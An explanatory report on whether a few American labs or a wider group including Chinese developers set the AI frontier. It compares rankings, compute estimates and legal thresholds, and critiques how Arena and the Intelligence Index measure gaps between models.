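# Will a few Western labs or a wider group including Chinese developers set the frontier of AI capability?

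## What is the AI frontier, and who competes there?

The AI frontier is the highest level of capability that any artificial intelligence model has reached by a given date. In early December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold the top places on most broad measures of capability. About a dozen Chinese developers follow, though researchers disagree about how far behind they are. Some observers expect the same few Western companies to keep setting the frontier, while others expect a wider group that includes Chinese developers to set it.

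### Models, training and benchmarks

Frontier AI models are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these numbers. The model first learns to predict the next fragment of text, or token, over trillions of tokens of writing and code. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. In the next stage, post-training, the model attempts tasks, the developer scores the attempts, and the same kind of procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Post-training alone can produce a new flagship model. The Beijing company Moonshot says on its Kimi blog that its best current model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is its July model with much more post-training, on tasks from hundreds of fields.

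These models are very big. Moonshot's July launch post for Kimi K3 lists 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reports 1.6 trillion for its V4-Pro, of which only 49 billion are active for any one token (DeepSeek, 2026).

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Engineers often estimate it for the first stage of training as 6 × active parameters × training tokens. A model with 50 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens of text would need roughly 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, which is why much of the argument about who can lead is about hardware. An organisation that trains its own large general-purpose models is called a "lab", even if it also sells phones or delivers food.

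Labs differ in whether they release their models' parameters, or weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and adapt it, and the developer cannot take it back. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or the developer's partners, and customers pay for access. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that the leading American companies chose closed models, which bring in subscriptions and licence fees, while many leading Chinese developers chose open ones. One recent exception to this pattern is Alibaba's November flagship, whose weights the company did not release, although it had released those of earlier models in the series (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026).

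Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the same rule for every model. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, consists of 132 programming jobs in real open-source projects. Scores depend on whether the project's maintainer would accept the model's change, and an attempt that fails any essential check gets zero. Cognition, the company that made the benchmark, keeps the tasks private so that no lab can train a model on them, which makes it a held-out benchmark. In late October the best model scored 46%.

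The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) averages nine benchmarks into its Intelligence Index, giving equal weight to office-style knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The choice of tests can change the gap between models a lot. When the firm switched to the current mix on 27 October, the leading model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12.

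"The frontier" can mean the best overall result or the best result on a particular kind of task. It can also include or exclude models that nobody outside the lab has used. The released frontier counts only models that outsiders can use, but even this boundary is slightly unclear, because Google opened two of its autumn models to selected users before the general public.

### The competitors in December 2026

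On 18 November the top three models on the Intelligence Index came from three different companies, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). In order:

- Anthropic, of San Francisco, with Claude Fable 5.2, which it announced on 9 November.
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also has it first on a test of scientific research workflows and on one of robotics.
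- Google, whose DeepMind division released Gemini 4 Neon as its fourth model in seven weeks.

Several other Western companies train large models of their own:

- Meta, the owner of Facebook, has Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents them as models for agents, meaning software that carries out tasks of many steps on a user's behalf.
- SpaceX makes Grok, a line it took over with the company xAI. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Grok 4.7 scores a little above that month's overall leader on knowledge work.
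- Mistral, of Paris, is the best-known European developer. It led none of the nine benchmarks in the Intelligence Index when the current version came out.
- Amazon and Nvidia also build models, though Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, leaves both outside the contest for first place.

The Chinese field is larger and its members have odder origins:

- Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. The company launched it on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November.
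- DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund's side project, has V4-Pro and the newer, lighter V4.1-Flash-1017. The name of a V5 turned up in its public code in late October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026), but V5 does not appear on the company's own list of releases.
- Z.ai, a spin-off from Tsinghua University, brought out GLM-5.4 in November. It can interpret images, which Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) lists as new for the series.
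- Alibaba, the online retailer, has Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters. It charges $1.50 per million tokens of input, against $8 for GPT-6.2 Astra.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao language models but has drawn more attention abroad with its video generator. Liu (2026), in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, dates the current version, Seedance 2.5, to 31 July.
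- Tencent, the company behind the messaging service WeChat, maintains its own family of models, Hunyuan.
- MiniMax, of Shanghai, has just released M4. Its founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 marks out of 100 and blamed a shortage of computing power, as Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, report.
- Xiaomi, which makes phones and over a hundred other products, has MiMo-V2.6-Pro, one of the models that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook in October by the account of Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.
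- Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June. Gul reports that it trained the model entirely on Chinese chips.

Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun and Baichuan have model families too, and The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big companies from other parts of the technology industry joining them. But the number of entrants is weak evidence of who will lead. On the October version of the Intelligence Index, the best models with downloadable weights, one from DeepSeek and one from Z.ai, scored below Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model.

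### From DeepSeek R1 to November 2026

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, V3.2 on 1 December 2025 and a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Meituan released LongCat 2.0. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max the same month (ABC News, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek released the full version of V4-Pro on the 13th. Google began giving selected users Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). In October Meta introduced Muse Wonder on the 12th, DeepSeek introduced V4.1-Flash-1017 on the 17th, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on the 23rd and Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon on the 28th. In November Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on the 16th, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra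 on the 17th and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 that month.

### Two rival claims

The first claim is that a few Western labs will continue to set the frontier, meaning that at almost any time over the next several years, one of them, most likely Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, will have the most capable model overall. Gul describes the current frontier as "largely a contest among just three companies".

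The rival claim, that a wider group including Chinese developers will set the frontier, can mean two things. It may mean that a Chinese model will at some point be the most capable overall, and that first place will then pass back and forth among many labs. Or it may mean that Chinese labs will lead at particular kinds of work while an American lab keeps the best overall score. Gul argues for something close to the second. He thinks there may never be a Chinese company that beats the American leaders on every measure, and expects instead many challengers that each lead in some area, as ByteDance has done in video.

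Gul's view is compatible with the first claim, since three American labs can lead overall while Chinese developers lead in video or coding. The late October results roughly fit this pattern. Anthropic's models led four of the nine benchmarks in the Intelligence Index, OpenAI's led two, and Google, Meta and Moonshot led one each. Moonshot narrowly led Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, where Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67%. Moonshot's own figures put Kimi at 65.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so which model leads depends on who ran the test.

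Both claims also combine two separate questions: how many labs lead, and which countries they come from. In July 2026, shortly after its release, Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the top three labs came from two countries. By mid-September, ABC News listed Kimi K3 in ninth place, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX. The leading group had grown to include more labs, but all of them were American. Google was not among them, and returned to the top three labs only two weeks later, with Gemini 4 Argon. So even if the frontier stays American, the companies that set it could change. In this debate, "Western" mostly means American, since no European lab is near the top.

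### Why the answer matters

The number of serious contenders changes what forecasters need to watch. If three companies set the frontier, forecasters can learn much of what they need to know about next year from those companies' budgets, chip orders and release schedules, and trouble at one company could noticeably slow progress. With a dozen contenders, a single failure matters less and surprises are more likely. Gul argues, for example, that China could still compete if one or two of its companies failed badly.

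Safety agreements depend more on nationality. Three American companies could in principle agree to hold back a dangerous capability, and one government could enforce the agreement. If Chinese labs can match it soon afterwards, a purely American agreement delays the capability only until they do, and a lasting agreement requires Beijing to take part. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has publicly warned of AI-assisted hacking and threats to political stability, which gives the two governments some common ground. But open weights complicate any deal, because a model that people have already downloaded stays in circulation whatever the governments sign.

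The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. DW explains that Washington regards its lead in AI as critical because it expects whoever controls the most advanced systems to dominate militarily and economically. The restrictions make most sense if a lack of computing power is what holds Chinese developers back. Yan's complaint about M4 supports that view, at least for MiniMax. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 shows that a Chinese company can train a competitive model without American chips, but not that one can reach the frontier that way. A country that never reaches the frontier may still get much of what it wants from AI. In a 22 November briefing summarised by Xinhua, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI pointed out that governments can use existing systems or adapt open-weight models instead of building frontier models.

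## What puts a lab in the top tier?

Gul gives two different lists of three American frontier labs in one article. The first names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) as the "model-first frontier labs", meaning companies founded to build models. The second describes the frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both lists are defensible, since the first sorts companies by what they were founded to do and the second by how good their models are. People who write about AI use at least seven tests of who belongs in the top tier, usually without saying which, and a lab can pass some while failing others.

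### Having the best score, or being close to it

The simplest test is whether a lab has the highest overall score at the time. This needs no arbitrary cut-off and follows from the meaning of "frontier", but the leader changes quickly. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 in early September. On 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra, 58 to 57. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead the next day, and by 18 November Anthropic had regained it.

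A one-point lead may also be noise. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and gives an uncertainty range for each score. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scores 147.4, just above OpenAI's earlier o3 at 146.8. But their ranges mostly overlap (145.1 to 149.4 for Grok 4 and 144.5 to 148.8 for o3), so nobody can say with much confidence which model was better.

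Different rankings also have different leaders. Arena is a public leaderboard built from users' blind votes between pairs of answers. In the week of 16–22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first there and no OpenAI model was in the overall top ten, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of rankings by the Chinese news site ifeng.

Counting every lab within a set distance of the leader avoids some of this trouble, because a lab keeps its place when a rival narrowly overtakes it, but the distance is hard to choose. The 3 August edition of ifeng's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) praised Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max for coming within 13 points of first place on Arena, with 1,496 against 1,509. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 13-point gap means that voters prefer the leader's answer about 52% of the time. A 13-point cutoff would have included Alibaba in August but left Google alone in the top tier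 by November, when Anthropic's best model was 21 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's was at least 26 behind.

Analysts can also measure the gap between labs in months. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months on the ECI. Months are easier to picture than points, and they still make sense when a testing firm changes its scale. But when progress speeds up, the same number of months represents a larger gap in capability.

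### Getting there first, staying there, and covering the field

Matching a result is usually easier than producing it first, because the follower already knows it can be done. A stricter test therefore counts only labs that have raised the frontier themselves. Record scores are a crude but usable stand-in for new capabilities. On the ECI, xAI barely passes with Grok 4, OpenAI passes with GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google passes with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0 that November. Anthropic passes with Claude Fable 5, which in June 2026 scored nearly five points above every other lab's best model on the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

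Counting the records each lab has set can mislead because the count depends heavily on release dates. GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 after 29 days, so if xAI had released the same model a month later, it would not have set a record.

Looking at several releases instead of one reduces the role of luck. Take the top three labs on the Intelligence Index at four dates in 2026:

- In mid-July they were Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot.
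- On 4 September they were Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, followed in order by SpaceX, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google, in the ranking of Artificial Analysis (2026).
- On 27 October they were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.
- On 18 November they were the same three again.

Two companies held a place every time, and the remaining place went to one of three others. Persistence is the best of these tests for separating an established leader from a lab with one very good model, but it is slow to reflect change. Google ranked seventh among labs in early September and first eight weeks later.

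Breadth matters because a general-purpose model that is excellent at one thing may be mediocre at another. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, against 91.8% for GPT-5, but only 40.0% on a set of hacking exercises called Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5. CAISI therefore described Kimi K2 Thinking as still behind the leading American models, and Chinese companies as working at their "domestic frontier" and at the frontier of open-weight models.

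The result of a breadth test can depend on which tasks it includes. In the November Arena tables, Anthropic and Google each had a model in the top ten overall, in front-end programming (building the part of a website that users see) and on tasks for agents. OpenAI had one in the top ten in two of the three. None of these tables covers video, where ByteDance is strong.

### Inputs and cut-offs

Training compute is a poor guide to which model is better, although analysts can estimate it without waiting for test results and a developer cannot raise it by training a model on the test questions. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and scores 138.7 on the ECI, while DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, nearly 90 times fewer, and scores 139.3. GPT-5 did better than Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of its compute, though Epoch AI marks both compute estimates as speculative.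 Training compute may still show which developers have the resources to lead next, if they use them well.

The last test is a fixed score. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) treats 50 on the Intelligence Index as the mark of a "frontier class" model, but notes that this threshold is unofficial. In July, Kimi K3 passed with 57, as did Z.ai's GLM-5.2, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the closest open Western model, had 38. The threshold is easy to apply and any number of labs can pass it, so it is useful for counting the companies that can build a very good model.

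However, a model's score can change with the version of the Index. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5 three points above Kimi K3, which puts it at about 60. By early September, the firm had switched to version 4.3, and the same model scored 50. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 59 to 47. At least four labs met the cut-off in July but only two did in September, although no model had got worse. Anyone who uses this cut-off has to give the version of the Index along with the score, and the cut-off probably needs resetting with each new version.

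### What the law counts as frontier

Lawmakers have mostly used compute to define the top tier. The European Union's AI Act has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in the category, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. A model below that threshold can still qualify if technical evaluations show such capabilities, or if the European Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The current wording is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

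The threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the July text still has 10²⁵. The threshold now has real consequences because the Commission has been able since 2 August to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

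California sets its threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents.

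To count as a "large frontier developer," a company and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The revenue can come from any source, so Google meets the threshold through advertising alone. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Companies that qualify must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

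The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two numbers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

Under the formula for training compute, a model with 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, uses 6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹¹ operations per token in its first stage of training. It would cross the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 34 trillion tokens and the American threshold of 10²⁶ after about 340 trillion.

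Neither threshold tracks capability closely. By Epoch AI's estimates, the European presumption would cover the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which scores 126 on the ECI, but not DeepSeek's R1, which scores 139. GPT-5 was probably below California's threshold when it had the best score in the world. Lawmakers use compute anyway because a company can calculate it for itself. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders could check. A benchmark score is poorly suited to telling developers in advance, because nobody knows it until the model exists.

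### Why lawmakers need a wider net than forecasters

It makes sense for regulators to cover many models that will turn out to be harmless, because including a harmless model mostly creates paperwork, while missing a dangerous one may lead to a disaster. SB 53 is aimed at single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. European law may even reach models that a company never releases, as Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

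Danger also depends on what a model can do, whatever its rank. If the best model in June could help someone build a biological weapon, a model that matches it in December can too, even if it ranks only twentieth by then. But a long list of qualifying models is little help to a forecaster who wants to know which lab's next release will raise the frontier. One projection cited by JD Supra has about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, which is more than anyone expects to compete for first place.

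California's legislators wanted to follow the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, but they also wrote that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The yearly review could make this conflict worse. If officials keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, they will release the companies behind it from the rules at about the time those companies reach capabilities that seemed dangerous a year earlier. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices that California has yet to settle.

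### Nine labs, seven tests

The table applies each test to nine labs. The distance and cut-off tests use the Intelligence Index from early September, the date for which published scores and ranks place all nine. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates for models released in 2025.

| Lab | First place overall, Sept–Nov 2026 | Within 5 points of the leader, Sept 2026 | Set an overall record, 2025–26 | Top-three lab at the four dates, July–Nov 2026 | Top ten on all three Arena tables, Nov 2026 | Over 10²⁵ operations, 2025 models | 50 on the Index, Sept 2026 |
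|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes, June 2026 | 4 of 4 | Yes | Yes (3.3 × 10²⁵) | Yes (53) |
| OpenAI | Yes, tied | Yes | Yes, Aug 2025 | 4 of 4 | No, two of three | Yes (6.6 × 10²⁵) | Yes (53) |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes, Nov 2025 | 2 of 4 | Yes | No estimate | No |
| Meta | No | Yes, just | No | 1 of 4 | No | No estimate | No (48) |
| SpaceX | No | No | Yes, July 2025 (as xAI) | 0 of 4 | No | Yes (5 × 10²⁶) | No |
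| Moonshot | No | No | No | 1 of 4 | No | No (4.2 × 10²⁴) | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | 0 of 4 | No | No (4.0 × 10²⁴) | No (36) |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | 0 of 4 | No, one of three | Yes (1.5 × 10²⁵) | No (40) |
| Z.ai | No | No | No | 0 of 4 | No | No (4.4 × 10²⁴) | No |

Only Anthropic passes every test. OpenAI fails only on breadth, because it is absent from Arena's overall top ten. Whether other labs qualify depends on the test. Google qualifies if the test is first place, but not if it is how close a lab was to the lead in early September, a test that Meta passes. SpaceX qualifies on compute and on a record that is now well over a year old. It is also the only one of the nine labs whose compute estimate exceeds California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On 2025 figures, it would therefore have been the only lab above the strictest legal threshold, though it now trails at least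 three others.

The Chinese labs do badly in nearly every column, though Alibaba passes on compute and Moonshot made the top three once, in July. They would have done better in a table for mid-July, when Moonshot was three points behind the leader, close enough to pass on distance, and both Moonshot and Z.ai passed the 50-point cut-off. A table for November would have looked worse for them. On the newest version of the Index, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 43, three points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) puts the best models of DeepSeek and Z.ai at 32 in late October, 26 points behind the leader.

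### What people mean by "three labs" and "the gap has closed"

The claim that three labs are at the frontier is usually based on which labs have recently ranked first. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each held or shared first place on a broad ranking this autumn. If Gul had required a lab to stay near the top since July, only two would have qualified. Gul also applies a stricter test to American companies than to Chinese ones. American companies must be competing for first place to count as part of the frontier, while Chinese companies count as having "frontier-grade" capability if they make competitive models, of which Gul finds dozens. Under the looser test, the American list would also include Meta and SpaceX.

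Lists of top models can also mislead because one lab can hold several places. On 8 December, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google filled the top ten of the Intelligence Index, and Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported in its headline that every Chinese model had dropped out. The best of them, MiniMax's M4, was twelfth. Since three companies held the first ten places, at most one other company could have been ahead of MiniMax, which makes it the fourth or fifth lab in the world by the same ranking. Arena's overall top ten in November included six Anthropic models.

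People who say the gap has closed or is closing generally rely on distance. ifeng concluded in August that Chinese models were continuing to close in on the best foreign ones, based on their ranks and scores on Arena. Counterpoint Research used both distance on the Intelligence Index and the 50-point cut-off. Neither looked at whether a Chinese lab had reached anything first or had stayed close for more than one release, and both wrote within three weeks of Kimi K3's launch.

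Huxiu also used distance but reached the opposite conclusion, with the gap growing from 4 points in January to 18 in December. Part of that increase came from the October change of tests, which weakens the comparison. Huxiu's case holds up for the last six weeks, when all the scores came from one version of the tests. In that period, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, widening the gap from 12 to 18.

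### Does a lab that follows by a few months set the frontier?

One test of whether a lab sets the frontier is whether removing its models would change the highest score at any date. Removing every Chinese model from the ECI would leave the highest score unchanged from 2023 to the end of 2025, because an American model held it throughout. Removing OpenAI's models would lower the best score in August 2025 from 150.0 to Grok 4's 147.4. By this test, a lab that always matches the leader a few months late does not set the frontier, however small the gap.

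Moonshot has led on at least one kind of task. In July its Kimi K3 model took first place on Arena's table for front-end programming, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631, though by 2 August Claude Opus 5 had 1,705.

The deletion argument also has a weakness. It assumes that the leaders would have built the same models without any followers, but ideas travel in both directions. Counterpoint Research cites Thinking Machines, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. The company says that the design of its open model Inkling largely follows DeepSeek-V3, and it used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training. But Thinking Machines had not reached 50 on the Index either, so its example is good evidence that Chinese labs influence other open models but rather weak evidence that they influence the best closed ones.

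The best case for saying that followers set the frontier depends on redefining it as the level of the best model anyone can download. That level is what matters to a hospital that must keep patient data on its own machines, or a government that does not want to depend on an American company. Chinese labs set it in July, and no open Western model was near it. They also largely determine how long a new capability stays exclusive to the few companies that reached it first.

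If the question is who will have the most capable model overall, the deletion argument seems right, and a lab that always follows other labs does not set the frontier.

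## How do public leaderboards rank models, and where do they mislead?

Arena rates models by people's preferences and the Intelligence Index rates them by test scores, but journalists and investors often quote the two as if they measured the same thing. In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena and Claude Fable 5.2 led the Index.

### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. Arena discards votes cast after the names appear, according to Contrary Research.

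Simply counting wins would be unfair, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents wins more often. Arena instead gives each model a rating, using what Arena's *FAQ* calls the Bradley-Terry system, a relative of the Elo ratings in chess. If model A has rating Ra and model B has rating Rb, the expected share of votes for A is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. If model A leads by 25 points, it wins 1/(1 + 10^(−25/400)) of the votes, or about 54%. A 100-point lead means 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%.

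Arena's software calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes, which lets it compare models that have never been matched against each other. If A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, each result implies a lead of about 70 points. A should then be about 141 points above C and beat it 69% of the time.

The calculation also corrects for some voter biases. When Arena first separated the effect of an answer's length and formatting from its content, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats. In these comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation, so Arena added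 corrections for both.

Each rating has a margin of error that shrinks as votes come in. In the November tables reported by ifeng, Gemini 4 Carbon had a margin of ±10 points after 4,262 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on the site since February, had ±3 after 84,188.

### What does a 2.7% lead mean?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, makes the best-known claim about the gap between American and Chinese models. It said in April that the gap in performance "has effectively closed". In March the top-scoring American model on Arena, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top-scoring Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI described this 39-point lead as 2.7%.

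That percentage is 39 divided by 1,464, the lower of the two ratings, and it has little meaning because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Arena normally multiplies its raw results by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". If it added nothing, the two models would have 503 and 464 points, and the same lead would be 8.4%. If it added 2,000, the lead would be 1.6%, though the votes would be identical in all three cases. Putting the 39 points into the formula gives a more informative result, which is that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

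Stanford HAI's report gives the best closed model's 49-point lead over the best open-weight model as 3.3% in its highlights and 3.4% in its main text. Dividing the lead by the higher rating gives 3.3%, and dividing it by the lower rating gives 3.4%.

The underlying ratings do show that Chinese labs caught up a great deal. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 the best American model had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese one fewer than 1,000. With a gap that large, voters would choose the American answer at least 85% of the time. But Chinese labs had done most of their catching up by February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was only 5 points behind OpenAI's o1. The gap was wider 13 months later, when Stanford HAI called it closed. It shrank to 13 points in early August 2026 but had grown back to 39 by late November, when Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had 1,488.

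Some coverage of Stanford HAI's report made the field look closer than the report did. The report says that four companies were within 25 points of each other, which is true of the American companies Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI. Its next sentence lists those four and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, as the "top tier". The United Nations University merged the two statements and put all six within 25 points, but they were spread over 79 points, enough for Anthropic's model to win about 61% of votes against DeepSeek's.

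The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had "collapsed" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023 to 2.7%. The older figures are differences in test scores, while the new one is a percentage of an Arena rating, so they can't be compared directly. By Stanford HAI's own method, the Arena gap in 2023 was over 30%.

### How weights can decide the winner

A weighted index avoids the arbitrary zero but requires someone to decide how much each test counts. Take two invented models, X and Y, and two tests, one of coding and one of office work:

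| Model | Coding | Office work | Index with equal weights | Index with 30% coding, 70% office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 40 | 55 | 49 |
| Y | 50 | 56 | 53 | 54.2 |

X is ahead of Y if coding counts for more than about 44% of the total, and behind if it counts for less. A software company and a law firm could reasonably choose different weights.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out the actual weights in the Intelligence Index. Four tests count for 15% each:

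- AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks
- FrontierCode, the programming benchmark
- Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of scientific tasks on a command line
- AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that also penalises made-up answers

The other five tests count for 5% or 10%.

Artificial Analysis also has to convert the results to the same units before averaging them. AA-Briefcase produces a rating like Arena's, so the firm subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1. A 400-point lead on that test therefore adds 3 points on the Index. It would add 6 if the firm divided by 1,000 instead.

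Another choice is who marks the work. On AA-Briefcase, the judges are AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis uses several judges to reduce any favouritism towards a judge's own family of models, but all of them come from the three labs at the top of the Index, and none is Chinese. That is awkward in an index that people use to compare countries, though it doesn't show that the results are biased, and several of the other tests use automatic checks instead. Changing the judges can also change the scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its graders in August, scores rose slightly, although the ranking stayed much the same.

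The Index also tests models mainly on English text, and the firm reports multilingual ability separately. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, argues in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that Chinese models can have an advantage on tasks in Chinese. If so, an index based on those tasks might rank models differently.

Because the Index changes from version to version, Raschka, who republishes the scores in a gallery of models, stores the date of each copy.

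### Private testing and The Leaderboard Illusion

Labs can test unreleased models on Arena under false names and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models.

When a lab enters several models, luck alone tends to inflate the best score. A model with about 3,000 votes has a margin of error of roughly ±10 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5. If a lab entered 27 identical copies of one model, the highest-scoring copy would on average land about two standard deviations, or 10 points, above the model's true rating.

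In its reply, Arena disputed the claim that private testing could add more than 100 points, because that number came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of random variation. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. This looks right for identical copies of a model, since the best of 50 would score about 2.25 standard deviations too high, or about 11 points.

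A lab's private versions of a model usually differ. Some may be chattier or more flattering than others, and the lab can pick the one that voters like best. More votes will not remove that advantage, because voters really do prefer that version. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena called optimising models for the preferences of millions of people "a positive thing". That is a fair answer for someone choosing a chatbot, but it is much less satisfactory for someone who wants to know which lab has the most capable model, because a model can climb the table by becoming more pleasant without improving at anything else.

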